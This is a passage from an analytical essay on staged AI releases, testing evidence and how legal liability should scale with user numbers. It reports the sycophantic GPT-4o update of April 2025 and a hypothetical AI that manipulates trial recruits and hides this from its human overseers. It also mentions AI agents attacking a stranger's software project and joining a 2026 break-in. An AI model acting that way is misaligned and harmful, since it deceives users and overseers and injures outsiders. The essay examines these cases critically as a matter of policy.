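All of this holds only if monitoring catches every failure. If it catches half of them, one million interactions with no recorded failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6 in a million, and the next stage could bring 60 failures. If it catches one in ten, the next stage could bring 300. The insurer's logs record what the chatbot wrote, so they would probably miss an electric shock, because a customer who gets one is unlikely to return to the chat to report it.

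Usage also has to stay similar from one stage to the next. Suppose the first million interactions took place in a dry summer and only 1,000 were about floods, all answered without failure. Those answers support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000 for flood questions. If storms come during the next stage and a tenth of its ten million interactions are about floods, the insurer could see 3,000 failures. It would do better to count flood questions separately and widen access only after seeing enough of them.

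Aircraft engineers reason in much the same way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime after perhaps 1,000 test flights. Those tests cannot cover the type's whole life, but they can be enough to give confidence in the small fleet that will fly in the first six months. If that fleet has no failures, its record counts as evidence for a larger fleet in the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, in which each expansion depends on a calculated minimum chance of getting through the next period without a failure. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that overly aggressive testing on real roads can cause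 hazardous events, which reduce confidence in the system.

### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has the most familiar staged release. Researchers usually give a new drug to a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often a few thousand, before a regulator decides whether to approve it. If 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a certain side effect, the zero-failure bound on its rate is one in 1,000. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in such a trial. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will have it. This is the reason for the duty Sharkey described to keep watching for new risks after approval.

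Doctors running a drug trial record illnesses that patients develop during it, even ones that may be unrelated to the drug, so they might find harms that nobody expected. An AI company that monitors its chat logs sees only the conversations, not what happens to users afterwards. Drug researchers also need the participants' consent, an ethics committee's approval and, in most countries, a regulator's permission. An AI company usually decides by itself when to move to the next stage of a release.

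Drugs also stay the same after approval, so each new patient adds to the evidence about one product, whereas OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. But a company can withdraw a chatbot far more quickly than a manufacturer can recall pills that patients already have at home.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of those five updates shows how a staged release can go wrong. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The model praised users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users and that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The fuller one, *Expanding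 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May.

According to the fuller account, the update combined several changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. In training, OpenAI rewards a model for replies that score well on a mixture of signals, and it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. That signal could favor agreeable replies, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

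The model then passed nearly all its tests. Its results on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including ones on behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered malicious users and serious subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

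Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprinted New York Times report, adds that users who had the new version in the A/B test were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI chose the good test results over a few people's unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

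The rollout began on a Thursday and reached everyone by Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday, 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got it back before paying users.

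OpenAI had followed the steps of a staged release, but its A/B test measured whether people liked the answers. People like flattery, so the fault raised the score. A larger A/B test would have produced the same misleading result with more statistical confidence. The update reached all users in about a day, and OpenAI needed about two more days to see the problem. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but fewer would then have complained, and staff might have taken longer to notice.

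Rollback returned users to the previous version, along with any faults it had. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the New York Times report, says that OpenAI's leaders had received a wave of puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the earlier version therefore probably didn't help all such users.

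OpenAI promised to block releases over faults in a model's personality or honesty even when the numbers look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned to have volunteers try some models before release. Deployment simulation came later, and its 20 categories include encouragement of delusions and of emotional reliance, so it might catch a similar update today. But its forecast on emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 failed, which is a reason not to count on it.

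### Whether early users become test subjects

People who receive an update in its first week are helping the company find out whether it is safe, usually without knowing it. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions asking the people in the A/B test for their consent. The early users bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to the company and to the people who get the corrected version. A drug company that tested a drug on people this way would be breaking the law in most countries.

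A staged release can be defended on the grounds that the early users would have faced the same risk anyway. Suppose a fault harms 10 users in a million. Releasing the product to 100 million people on one day would harm 1,000 of them. If the company instead starts with one million people, notices the fault and withdraws the product, about 10 are harmed and 990 others are spared. I find this persuasive, but it assumes that the company would have released the same product either way. A company that expects to catch faults in the first stage may do less testing beforehand, which would leave the early users worse off.

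Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose a condition for release that partly addresses this. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is already safe enough for mass production. They doubt that anyone can show this for a self-driving car that relies on machine learning. They would accept a release if the expected level of safety is acceptable but too uncertain, provided that the company can be relied on to reduce that uncertainty aggressively using what it learns afterwards. On this view, a company may use the first stage to establish how safe a product is, but it needs good reason to think the product safe before anyone uses it. An insurer that had never tested its chatbot with questions about floods would not meet the condition.

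Asking for volunteers, as OpenAI planned to do, answers the complaint about consent more directly. But people who sign up to try new software differ from later customers, so software that causes no problems among volunteers may still cause them after a wider release. Volunteers also cannot consent on behalf of others. When an agent attacks a stranger's software project or writes to a customer's former husband, the person harmed never agreed to take part and may never have heard of the product.

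Shadow deployment and simulation avoid the problem because no user acts on the new model's answers. A company can use both before it exposes anyone to the model, which leaves fewer faults for the first users to discover. The remaining faults are mostly rare or grow over long use, and whether it is fair to look for them by testing on the public depends a good deal on whether the harm can be undone. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in a day, but it could not undo a decision that somebody had already made on the chatbot's advice.

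## How ordinary liability grows with the number of users

Some faults will reach the public however carefully a company stages a release. If one injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the company should have done more to prevent it. Under ordinary negligence law, the answer already depends on how many people use the product.

### A barge in a crowded harbour

The best-known American version of the rule comes from a shipping accident. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour while a tug's crew moved other barges nearby. Her lines gave way, and she drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the evening before, and she sank because nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand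 of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, left the barge's owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

which means that the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Hand added that the danger varies with place and time. It is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where crews constantly move barges about. More barges nearby meant more chances of an accident, and more users mean the same for a chatbot.

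Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice about electricity, and that a repair would cost $2 million. The fault gives each user a one-in-a-million chance of injury every year, and an injury costs $500,000. The expected harm is 50 cents per user per year, so the repair is worth its cost once the model has more than 4 million users.

| Users | Expected harm in a year | Does the formula require the $2 million repair? |
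|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| 4 million | $2 million | This is the break-even point |
| 100 million | $50 million | Yes |

These figures cover only one year of harm. If the repair protects users for four years, the break-even point falls to 1 million users.

The number of users matters so much because the repair costs the same for one customer as for 100 million. Other precautions cost more as use grows. If the company paid people to check every conversation about floods, the cost would rise as fast as the harm. A check that costs 40 cents per user per year would be worth having at any number of users, and one that costs 60 cents would never be. Filters that block some harmless answers are partly like this, because they inconvenience every additional user.

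Juries seldom see this calculation. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by a Yale law professor, quotes California's standard instruction, which tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The preamble to California's 2025 law on advanced AI is closer to Hand's idea because it expects developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but a preamble does not itself create a duty.

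### How much testing wide use justifies

In that example the developer already knew about the fault, but developers usually have to find a fault first. The same reasoning can suggest how much testing is worth paying for. No court uses the illustration that follows.

Let m be the number of tests and c the cost of each one. Suppose that testing and repair leave a failure rate of a/m, so that twice as much testing halves the rate. The constant a describes how fault-prone the model was to begin with. If people use the model n times and each failure causes a loss L, the total cost of testing and harm is

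c × m + n × L × a/m

The first part grows with testing and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where one more test costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents, which happens when c = a × n × L/m². Solving for m gives

m = √(a × n × L / c)

The amount of testing worth doing grows with the square root of use, so a hundred times more use justifies ten times more testing. The table assumes that *a* is 0.02, each failure causes a loss of $500,000 and each test costs $1.

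| Uses | Justified tests | Failure rate that remains | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1 in 5 million | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 in 50 million | 2 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 1 in 500 million | 20 |

The widely used model is far safer per use but injures more people, even though its developer has done all the testing that is worth its cost. That testing is also far too little to prove that failures are extremely rare. Under the zero-failure bound, a developer that wanted evidence of no more than about one failure in 10 billion uses would need 30 billion tests without a failure, 3,000 times as many as the formula justifies.

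The assumption that doubling the tests halves the failure rate is probably too optimistic. If testing reduced a model's failure rate only as quickly as it did for Littlewood and Strigini's command and control system, 100 times as much use would justify roughly 20 times as much testing, rather than 10 times. The formula also covers only failures that the testers would recognise.

### The harm that remains after reasonable care

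In the last row of the table, a model hurts 20 people although its developer was careful, so the developer owes them nothing under a negligence rule.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell used the example of drivers and pedestrians. Even careful drivers sometimes hit people, so every additional mile adds a little expected harm. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes reasonable care does not pay for that harm, and so may make trips that are worth less to him than the harm they are expected to cause. Under strict liability the driver pays for every accident, so he makes a trip only if it is worth more than its expected harm. Shavell called the amount of driving the activity level, to distinguish it from the care taken on each trip.

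For a chatbot, the activity level is the number of uses. Let B(n) be the benefit of n uses and h the expected harm that remains in each use after reasonable care. Society does best when B(n) − n × h is largest, which means expanding until one more use adds a benefit of exactly h. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for the remaining harm, so it expands until one more use adds no benefit. Under strict liability it pays n × h, so the number of uses that is best for the company is also best for society. This assumes that everyone who is hurt sues and recovers the full loss. Many do not, which is one reason some scholars want payments to grow faster than use.

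In the middle row of the table, h is one cent. A strictly liable company would have to earn at least a cent more from each use or give up the uses that are worth less. Negligence differs less from strict liability than Shavell's model implies, because he assumed that courts set the same standard of care however much the injurer does. If the standard rises with use, each additional use also obliges the company to test a little more. With the table's figures, the extra testing costs half a cent per additional use at 100 million uses, so the company faces half of the true cost.

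Courts could in principle include the activity level in the standard of care. Shavell thought they usually don't because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. He pointed out that the same problem affects anything else courts leave out of the standard. If they never ask how much a firm spends on safety research, for example, the firm will probably spend too little on it.

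The argument is strongest when the injured people are strangers, like the volunteer whose software project an AI agent attacked in July 2026. Customers can protect themselves to some extent. If diners know the risk of food poisoning, they take it into account and eat out the right amount, even if a careful restaurant owes them nothing. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. The insurer's customers can hardly know the odds of dangerous advice when the insurer has been unable to measure them.

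Strict liability can also encourage too much use. In Shavell's example, a man who knows that the maker of his power mower will pay for any injury may mow carefully but still too often. Similarly, a customer who expected compensation for any bad advice might ask a chatbot about wiring instead of calling an electrician.

### The case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, both of which already carry strict liability in American law. The July incidents give this comparison some support, since the agents did things their testers had not anticipated. The comparison fits much less well for an ordinary chatbot that answers questions about an insurance policy.

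Most American courts treat an activity as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, only if it is uncommon. A company could therefore argue that its product is too widely used for strict liability. An activity may count as common even if only one company carries it on, as when a gas supplier runs pipelines throughout a community. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop this condition. He reasons that if strict liability makes sense for the only person in town who does something dangerous, it makes just as much sense when many people do it, and the total harm is then greater. He found no other country with such a rule.

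Shavell adds that strict liability encourages precautions that a court would have trouble checking. A construction firm may know that its old crane is riskier than a new one, and that nobody could prove in court that it should have replaced it. It would replace the crane only if it had to pay for accidents regardless of fault. AI developers know far more than any judge about which additional tests might find a problem, so this advantage of strict liability could be large.

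According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also argues that negligence law leaves victims without a remedy when current science cannot predict or prevent a failure, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Even if the developer tested too little, the victim must show that proper testing would have prevented the injury.

This could be very hard for a rare fault. If the fault appears once in a million uses, the flooded customer would need to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have run about 700,000 more tests, because fewer would probably have missed it.

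### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, for example, an appeals court allowed juries to infer that a defendant's conduct caused an accident if the conduct was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely. A judge who followed that approach would not require the customer to prove how many tests it would have taken.

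Ramakrishnan argues that even when nobody could prevent a model's failures, releasing it with a large remaining risk can be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case from 1951, a judge wrote that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

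This seems right for models that are too dangerous to release, but it doesn't fully answer Shavell, because many products are worth releasing despite some remaining risk. A court might well rule that a developer should have kept a model off the market, but it is very unlikely to rule that the developer should have stopped at 60 million users.

Ramakrishnan's main argument is that strict liability might lead developers to offer too little. Under negligence, a careful company does not pay for all the harm it causes, but it does not collect all the benefit it creates either. For example, a model might teach somebody to write software that thousands of others use for free, and the developer earns nothing from them. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm while still receiving only part of the benefit. Manufacturers have probably stopped making some useful vaccines for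 this reason.

Suppose each use of the model causes outsiders one cent of expected harm and brings them one cent of benefit. The two cancel out, so the company makes the right choice if it ignores both, as a careful company would under negligence. If outsiders gain nothing, strict liability gives the right amount of use. Nobody has measured either figure for a general-purpose chatbot. Both figures vary from use to use, and the people who benefit are often different from the people who are hurt.

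Shavell would keep strict liability and have the government subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan doubts that this could work for AI, because a general subsidy would not change what the model says. If a developer must pay whenever somebody misuses an answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it has a reason to make its model refuse the question, however large its subsidy. Only a subsidy tied to such answers would help, and no government could easily run one for everything people ask. The objection is strong for information that helps most people and harms a few, but weak for advice that helps nobody, such as telling someone to switch on the electricity in a flooded kitchen.

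### Harm too large to pay for

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would make the developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable for catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon that an AI model helped somebody build. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability works especially badly for catastrophes, because no company can lose more than it owns. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes, and a catastrophe would cause $200 billion of harm. The last two columns add the cost of each programme to the expected loss.

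| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for society | Total for a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a developer that cares only about money would choose the basic one. Negligence helps somewhat in this example, because a careful developer is not liable, but not enough to get the best result. If courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because it would pay $50 million and face no further cost, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic one. If courts required the comprehensive programme, however, it would still be cheaper to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

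Wide use makes bankruptcy more likely when one fault hurts many people at once. A large company might pay little for a thousand separate injuries spread over ten years, but the same number of injuries from one storm could bankrupt a small insurer.

Either kind of liability can also discourage testing. A developer that looks for harm and finds it has created evidence for future claimants, and if it releases the model anyway, a jury may add punitive damages. Strict liability removes some of this problem because claimants no longer need to prove carelessness, but they still need to prove what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that publishes its model's weights and so has no logs of how people use it. Victims of a cyberattack would struggle to show that the attacker had used that model. Under negligence, a court could at least treat the decision to publish as careless.

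Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that lawsuits are not enough and that independent experts or officials need the legal power to check that developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

### Rules that differ by the kind of harm

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, without further proof of what the developer did wrong. The insurer's advice about the flooded kitchen would probably count as a plain malfunction, while a reasonable but mistaken medical diagnosis would not. The insurer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability limited to plain malfunctions.

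Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, likewise argue for different rules for different uses of AI. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests that the case for liability without fault depends on what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not apply such liability to AI financial advisers, because a falling market hurts all their clients at once and an adviser cannot prevent the fall.

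By that test, the insurer is a fairly good candidate for strict liability when its chatbot's advice leads to an electric shock. It can reduce the risk by changing the chatbot's instructions or blocking the subject, and it can buy cover for occasional injuries. Cover would be harder to find for the many injuries that could result if a storm sent thousands of customers to the faulty chatbot in one week.

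## Should liability grow faster than the number of users?

If everyone hurt by a product sued and recovered their full loss, doubling the product's use would double its expected harm and so double the company's payments. Some scholars think the largest technology companies should pay more than this proportional amount. Several of their arguments support only the more modest claim that companies should pay at least in proportion to use, which they probably don't at present.

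### What a steeper schedule would charge

Suppose a government charges AI companies according to their number of users, and asks $1 million of a company with 1 million users. A company with n users pays

$1 million × (n / 1 million)^k

The exponent k sets how steeply the charge rises with the number of users. When k is 1, the charge is a constant $1 per user. When k is 1.2, the charge multiplies by about 2.3 each time the number of users doubles.

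| Users | k = 1 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 100 million | $100 million | $251 million | $1 billion |
| 1 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $32 billion |

The exponents are only illustrations, but the choice between them greatly affects liability for the largest companies. It also affects small companies, which would face less liability under a steeper schedule.

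Shavell's point about activity levels implies that a company grows to the right size if each additional user costs it as much as that user adds in expected harm. With k at 1.2, a company with 100 million users pays about $3 in added liability for one more user. If that user adds only $1 of expected harm, the company will turn away a customer who would have brought in $2, leaving society a dollar worse off. Making liability grow faster than the number of users therefore makes sense only if harm also grows faster, or if something keeps the company from paying for the harm it does.

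### Whether harm outgrows use

Ohm (2018), in *Regulating at Scale*, argues that liability should grow faster than the number of users. American statutes often calculate liability by multiplying the number of victims by a fixed sum, such as $10,000 for each person wiretapped or about $40,000 for each child monitored without a parent's consent. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks this method penalizes the biggest companies too little. In his view, a platform with a billion users is more than 100 times as powerful and potentially harmful as a company with ten million.

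One of his reasons is moral. People may feel a stronger need to prevent a small harm to one million of a billion users than the same harm to ten of 10,000, although the rate of injury is the same. That seems right, but a proportional rule already makes the larger company pay 100,000 times as much. A moral case for liability that grows faster than the number of users would require the millionth victim's injury to count for more than the tenth's, and it is hard to see why it should.

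His second reason is that a digital service spreads wherever there is internet access, so its provider can ignore local regulators. This is an enforcement problem, and a small service can cause it too. His third reason is that size brings power, particularly in AI, so we can expect more of the largest platforms. That is a good argument for a higher standard of care, which ordinary negligence law already requires as use grows.

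The harm large companies cause could also grow more slowly than the use of their software, the opposite of what Ohm describes, if they take more care in testing. In the earlier illustration of how much testing wide use justifies, a hundredfold increase in use raised expected failures only tenfold, because the developer had more reason to test.

### Harms that only wide use creates

*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) makes a stronger case by separating two meanings of "scale". Sometimes scale means "more", and the same kind of harm grows with the amount of an activity, though not necessarily in a straight line. At other times scale means "different", and new kinds of effect appear. Its clearest example is vaccination. Once enough people are immune, a disease stops spreading, but a population with 80% of the necessary immunity does not get 80% of that protection.

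They describe four ways in which wide use can change a problem:

- **The people affected.** Data about some people reveals patterns that companies can use against others who never supplied any.
- **The kind of harm.** A few delivery robots are a nuisance, but enough of them can change the character of a walkable neighbourhood.
- **The original judgement.** Web designs that trick people, such as a tiny button for closing a window, look trivial one at a time. When they are everywhere, they may make people distrustful of the whole online environment.
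- **The remedies that work.** A right to have one's data deleted may help in an individual case and still do little about a whole industry's practices.

For the second kind of change, they draw on the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who studied what happens when many organisations adopt the same decision-making algorithm. Human decision-makers are arbitrary in different ways, so someone rejected by one employer for a silly reason can try another. If every employer uses the same algorithm, they will all reject the same person.

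Suppose ten insurers each wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, and a million people apply to all ten. The insurers make 500,000 wrongful refusals in total, whatever software they use. But the number of people refused by all ten depends on how many of the insurers share a model.

| Insurers sharing one model | People refused by all ten |
|---|---|
| None | Practically nobody |
| 8 | 125 |
| 9 | 2,500 |
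| 10 | 50,000 |

When the tenth insurer adopts the model, its use rises by about a ninth and the number of people shut out rises twentyfold. With an exponent of 1.2, liability would rise by only about 13%. The number of users is also the wrong measure, because the harm comes from the model's share of the market. A model with 50 million users spread over many countries might shut nobody out, while one with a million users in a single small country might shut out thousands.

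A rule requiring insurers to have a person reconsider each refusal would also probably help the 50,000 more than any fine. McKenna and Hartzog make the related point that class actions, in which many victims sue together, add up the losses of their members but don't have to address effects on anyone else.

Kolt (2024) considers larger shocks, which he calls "algorithmic black swans". A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 recession or the Covid-19 pandemic. Kolt argues that the widespread adoption of unsafe AI could cause such events, for instance if a system that controls critical infrastructure malfunctions. This could happen if a fault in one model simultaneously reached every organisation that uses it. Hospitals and electricians will cope if the insurer's chatbot hurts 1,000 people over ten years, but if it hurts them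 all during one storm, some will wait for treatment and their injuries will get worse. In that case harm grows faster than use, though nobody knows how much faster or at what point this begins.

McKenna and Hartzog say that lawmakers could make a technology more expensive to use as its scale increases, but they warn that scale does not always justify more regulation and can even justify less. Electric cars were dangerous at first because pedestrians listen for engines, so regulators required the cars to make artificial noises. If every car were electric, people would probably stop relying on sound. Customers may likewise learn, painfully, not to ask a chatbot about wiring once everybody knows somebody who got a bad answer.

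### Injuries that never reach a court

Many people who are hurt never sue. A customer may not realise the chatbot's advice was wrong, may have kept no record of it, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Let q be the share of injuries for which the company pays. If the product is used n times and the expected harm from each use is h, the company pays only n × h × q.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, propose a remedy. Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation. The two economists argue that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should be the actual harm multiplied by 1/q. The company then pays

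n × h × q × (1/q) = n × h

which is the full harm. The idea is much older than modern economics, and versions of it appear in Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham.

In the earlier example of the $2 million repair, the dangerous advice caused 50 cents of expected harm per user each year, so the repair was worth its cost above 4 million users. If only one injured customer in ten receives compensation, the company expects to pay 5 cents per user, and a company that cares only about money will not make the repair until it has 40 million users. Multiplying each award by ten brings the threshold back to 4 million.

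This is a good argument for larger awards, but by itself it only justifies raising total payments to a level proportional to use. It would justify steeper growth only if q fell as the number of users rose, and q could easily rise instead. A widely used product leaves many victims with similar stories, and lawyers can find them and bring their cases together, as in the twelve coordinated California cases about ChatGPT. A small company's single victim may not find a lawyer at all.

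Courts would also have to estimate q, the share of injuries that lead to payment, which depends on cases they never see. It differs between kinds of harm, since an electric shock in a flooded kitchen is much easier to trace than a gradual increase in loneliness. If a court assumes that one injury in ten leads to payment when the truth is one in two, the company pays five times the harm it caused. Larger awards also attract more lawsuits, so the multiplier itself will raise q.

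American law sets two further obstacles. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for reprehensible conduct, a requirement that Calandrillo (2010) calls unjustifiable on deterrence grounds. He would impose them on a defendant who had previously escaped liability, even by luck. He is equally critical of enormous awards made simply because a defendant's conduct was offensive, which he thinks can deter too much and raise prices. And in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A q of 10% requires punitive damages of exactly nine times the compensation, but a q of 1% requires 99 times.

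Rhee, in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*, objects that the standard theory ignores the unpredictability of rare, very large awards, which can push companies into financial distress. An insurer with 1 million users and one injury a year would pay $500,000 a year if it had to pay for every injury. With a q of 10% and awards multiplied by ten, it would pay nothing in most years and $5 million about once a decade. The average is the same, but a small firm might not survive the bad year. A company with 100 million users would face about ten such awards a year and could plan for them, so the multiplier is hardest on companies with few users.

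### Losses larger than the company

Because a company cannot pay more than it owns, liability can stop rising just where the harm is greatest.

Suppose that about once in ten years a faulty update to the chatbot injures 10 users in every million within a week, at a cost of $500,000 per injury. The harm in that week averages $5 per user. The table shows what a company with $100 million in assets could pay.

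| Users | Harm in the bad week | What the company can pay | Share of the harm paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5 million | $5 million | All |
| 20 million | $100 million | $100 million | All |
| 100 million | $500 million | $100 million | One fifth |
| 1 billion | $5 billion | $100 million | One fiftieth |

Above 20 million users, this company would pay nothing extra for the additional harm. Companies with more users usually own more, so in practice the limit rises as they grow. The limit is most likely to matter for a small developer whose model reaches millions of people through other companies' products or through weights that anyone can download.

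A steeper schedule of damages would not help, because a company that cannot pay $500 million cannot pay $1 billion either. The law has to make the company pay before the disaster, through compulsory insurance or a fee, or find a smaller event to charge it for.

Weil takes the last of these routes in the Noema article where he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too great for a lawsuit after the event to deter anyone. Suppose an AI system causes ordinary harm that the company can pay for, but the case shows that things could easily have gone much worse. Weil would have the court charge the company for the ordinary harm and add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk.

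His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. When it struggles to recruit people honestly, it manipulates them into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. If some of them are hurt, compensation would cover only their injuries. But the incident would also have shown that the company had deployed a system that would deceive people to complete its task, and the same system with more power might have done far more damage.

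Suppose a court found that the company had run a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 million, which the court would add to the victims' compensation. The company would then have an incentive to reduce the risk of a loss that has never happened and that it could never have paid for.

A jury would struggle to arrive at a figure like one in 10,000, because it would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Developers find it hard to measure even a one-in-a-million fault in a chatbot that they can test repeatedly. Two juries' estimates might differ by a factor of 100, and their awards would differ by the same factor. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident reaching court first, so a system that works well until it fails disastrously would never trigger the payment. Liability can already discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan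 pointed out, and developers would be most tempted not to look for faults when a record of a near miss could cost them $100 million.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face seems to be the kind of event Weil has in mind. The agents took a limited amount of private data, so ordinary compensation might be small, but about 700 of them joined the attack. It is unclear whether a court could put a figure on how much worse it might have been.

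*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) looks to nuclear power as a precedent for AI disasters that are very large but still insurable. Trout also cites an older argument for strict liability by the legal scholar George Fletcher, that people should answer for risks far greater than any their victims impose on them. A developer puts millions of people at risk, while they pose almost no risk to it. But the same imbalance exists for a company with a thousand users, so the argument supports strict liability at every size and doesn't establish how fast payments should rise.

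### Charging more than the harm for ordinary accidents

Another way around the limit on a company's assets is to make it pay more for the accidents it can afford. Chen and Hua analyse this approach in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, using an economic model of partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars. In the model, both the AI and its human user can make mistakes that hurt third parties. The AI could also cause harm so large that making the company pay for all of it is impractical. The company chooses how much the product does by itself and how much to spend on safety research.

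One paper finds that raising the company's liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when it reduces research spending. Hua (2024) adds that the best level of liability differs between the AI and the human user even when they cause identical losses.

For example, suppose each mile that a car drives itself causes one cent of expected loss from ordinary crashes, and half a cent from the chance that one software fault will crash thousands of cars together. The company will never pay for the second kind of loss, so each mile costs it one cent instead of the true one and a half, and it will let the software drive too much. If courts charge the company one and a half times the actual loss for each ordinary crash, it faces the true cost of every mile.

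Under the surcharge, the company saves three quarters of a cent per mile if its engineers halve the number of ordinary crashes, but nothing if they halve the chance of the mass crash, so the surcharge does not steer their work toward the mass crash. This fits the other main result in Chen and Hua's paper. They find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and of "balanced" research that reduces the AI's general risk. When the research is aimed specifically at the extreme risk, liability cannot achieve the best outcome, and regulation that limits the risk directly can do better.

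This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a schedule, because it gives a reason to set payments above the harm even if every victim sues. It is theoretical, though, and its practical value depends on somebody knowing how large the extreme risk is. In the example, the surcharge per mile is the same however many cars are on the road. It would have to grow with the fleet only if the unpaid share of the harm grew too, as it does in the table of the bad week, where the company with 20 million users leaves nothing unpaid and the one with 100 million leaves $4 per user unpaid. In that case the surcharge per user should rise with the number of users but never exceed the $5 of harm per user, so the company's total payment again ends up proportional to the harm.

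### Objections to a steeper schedule

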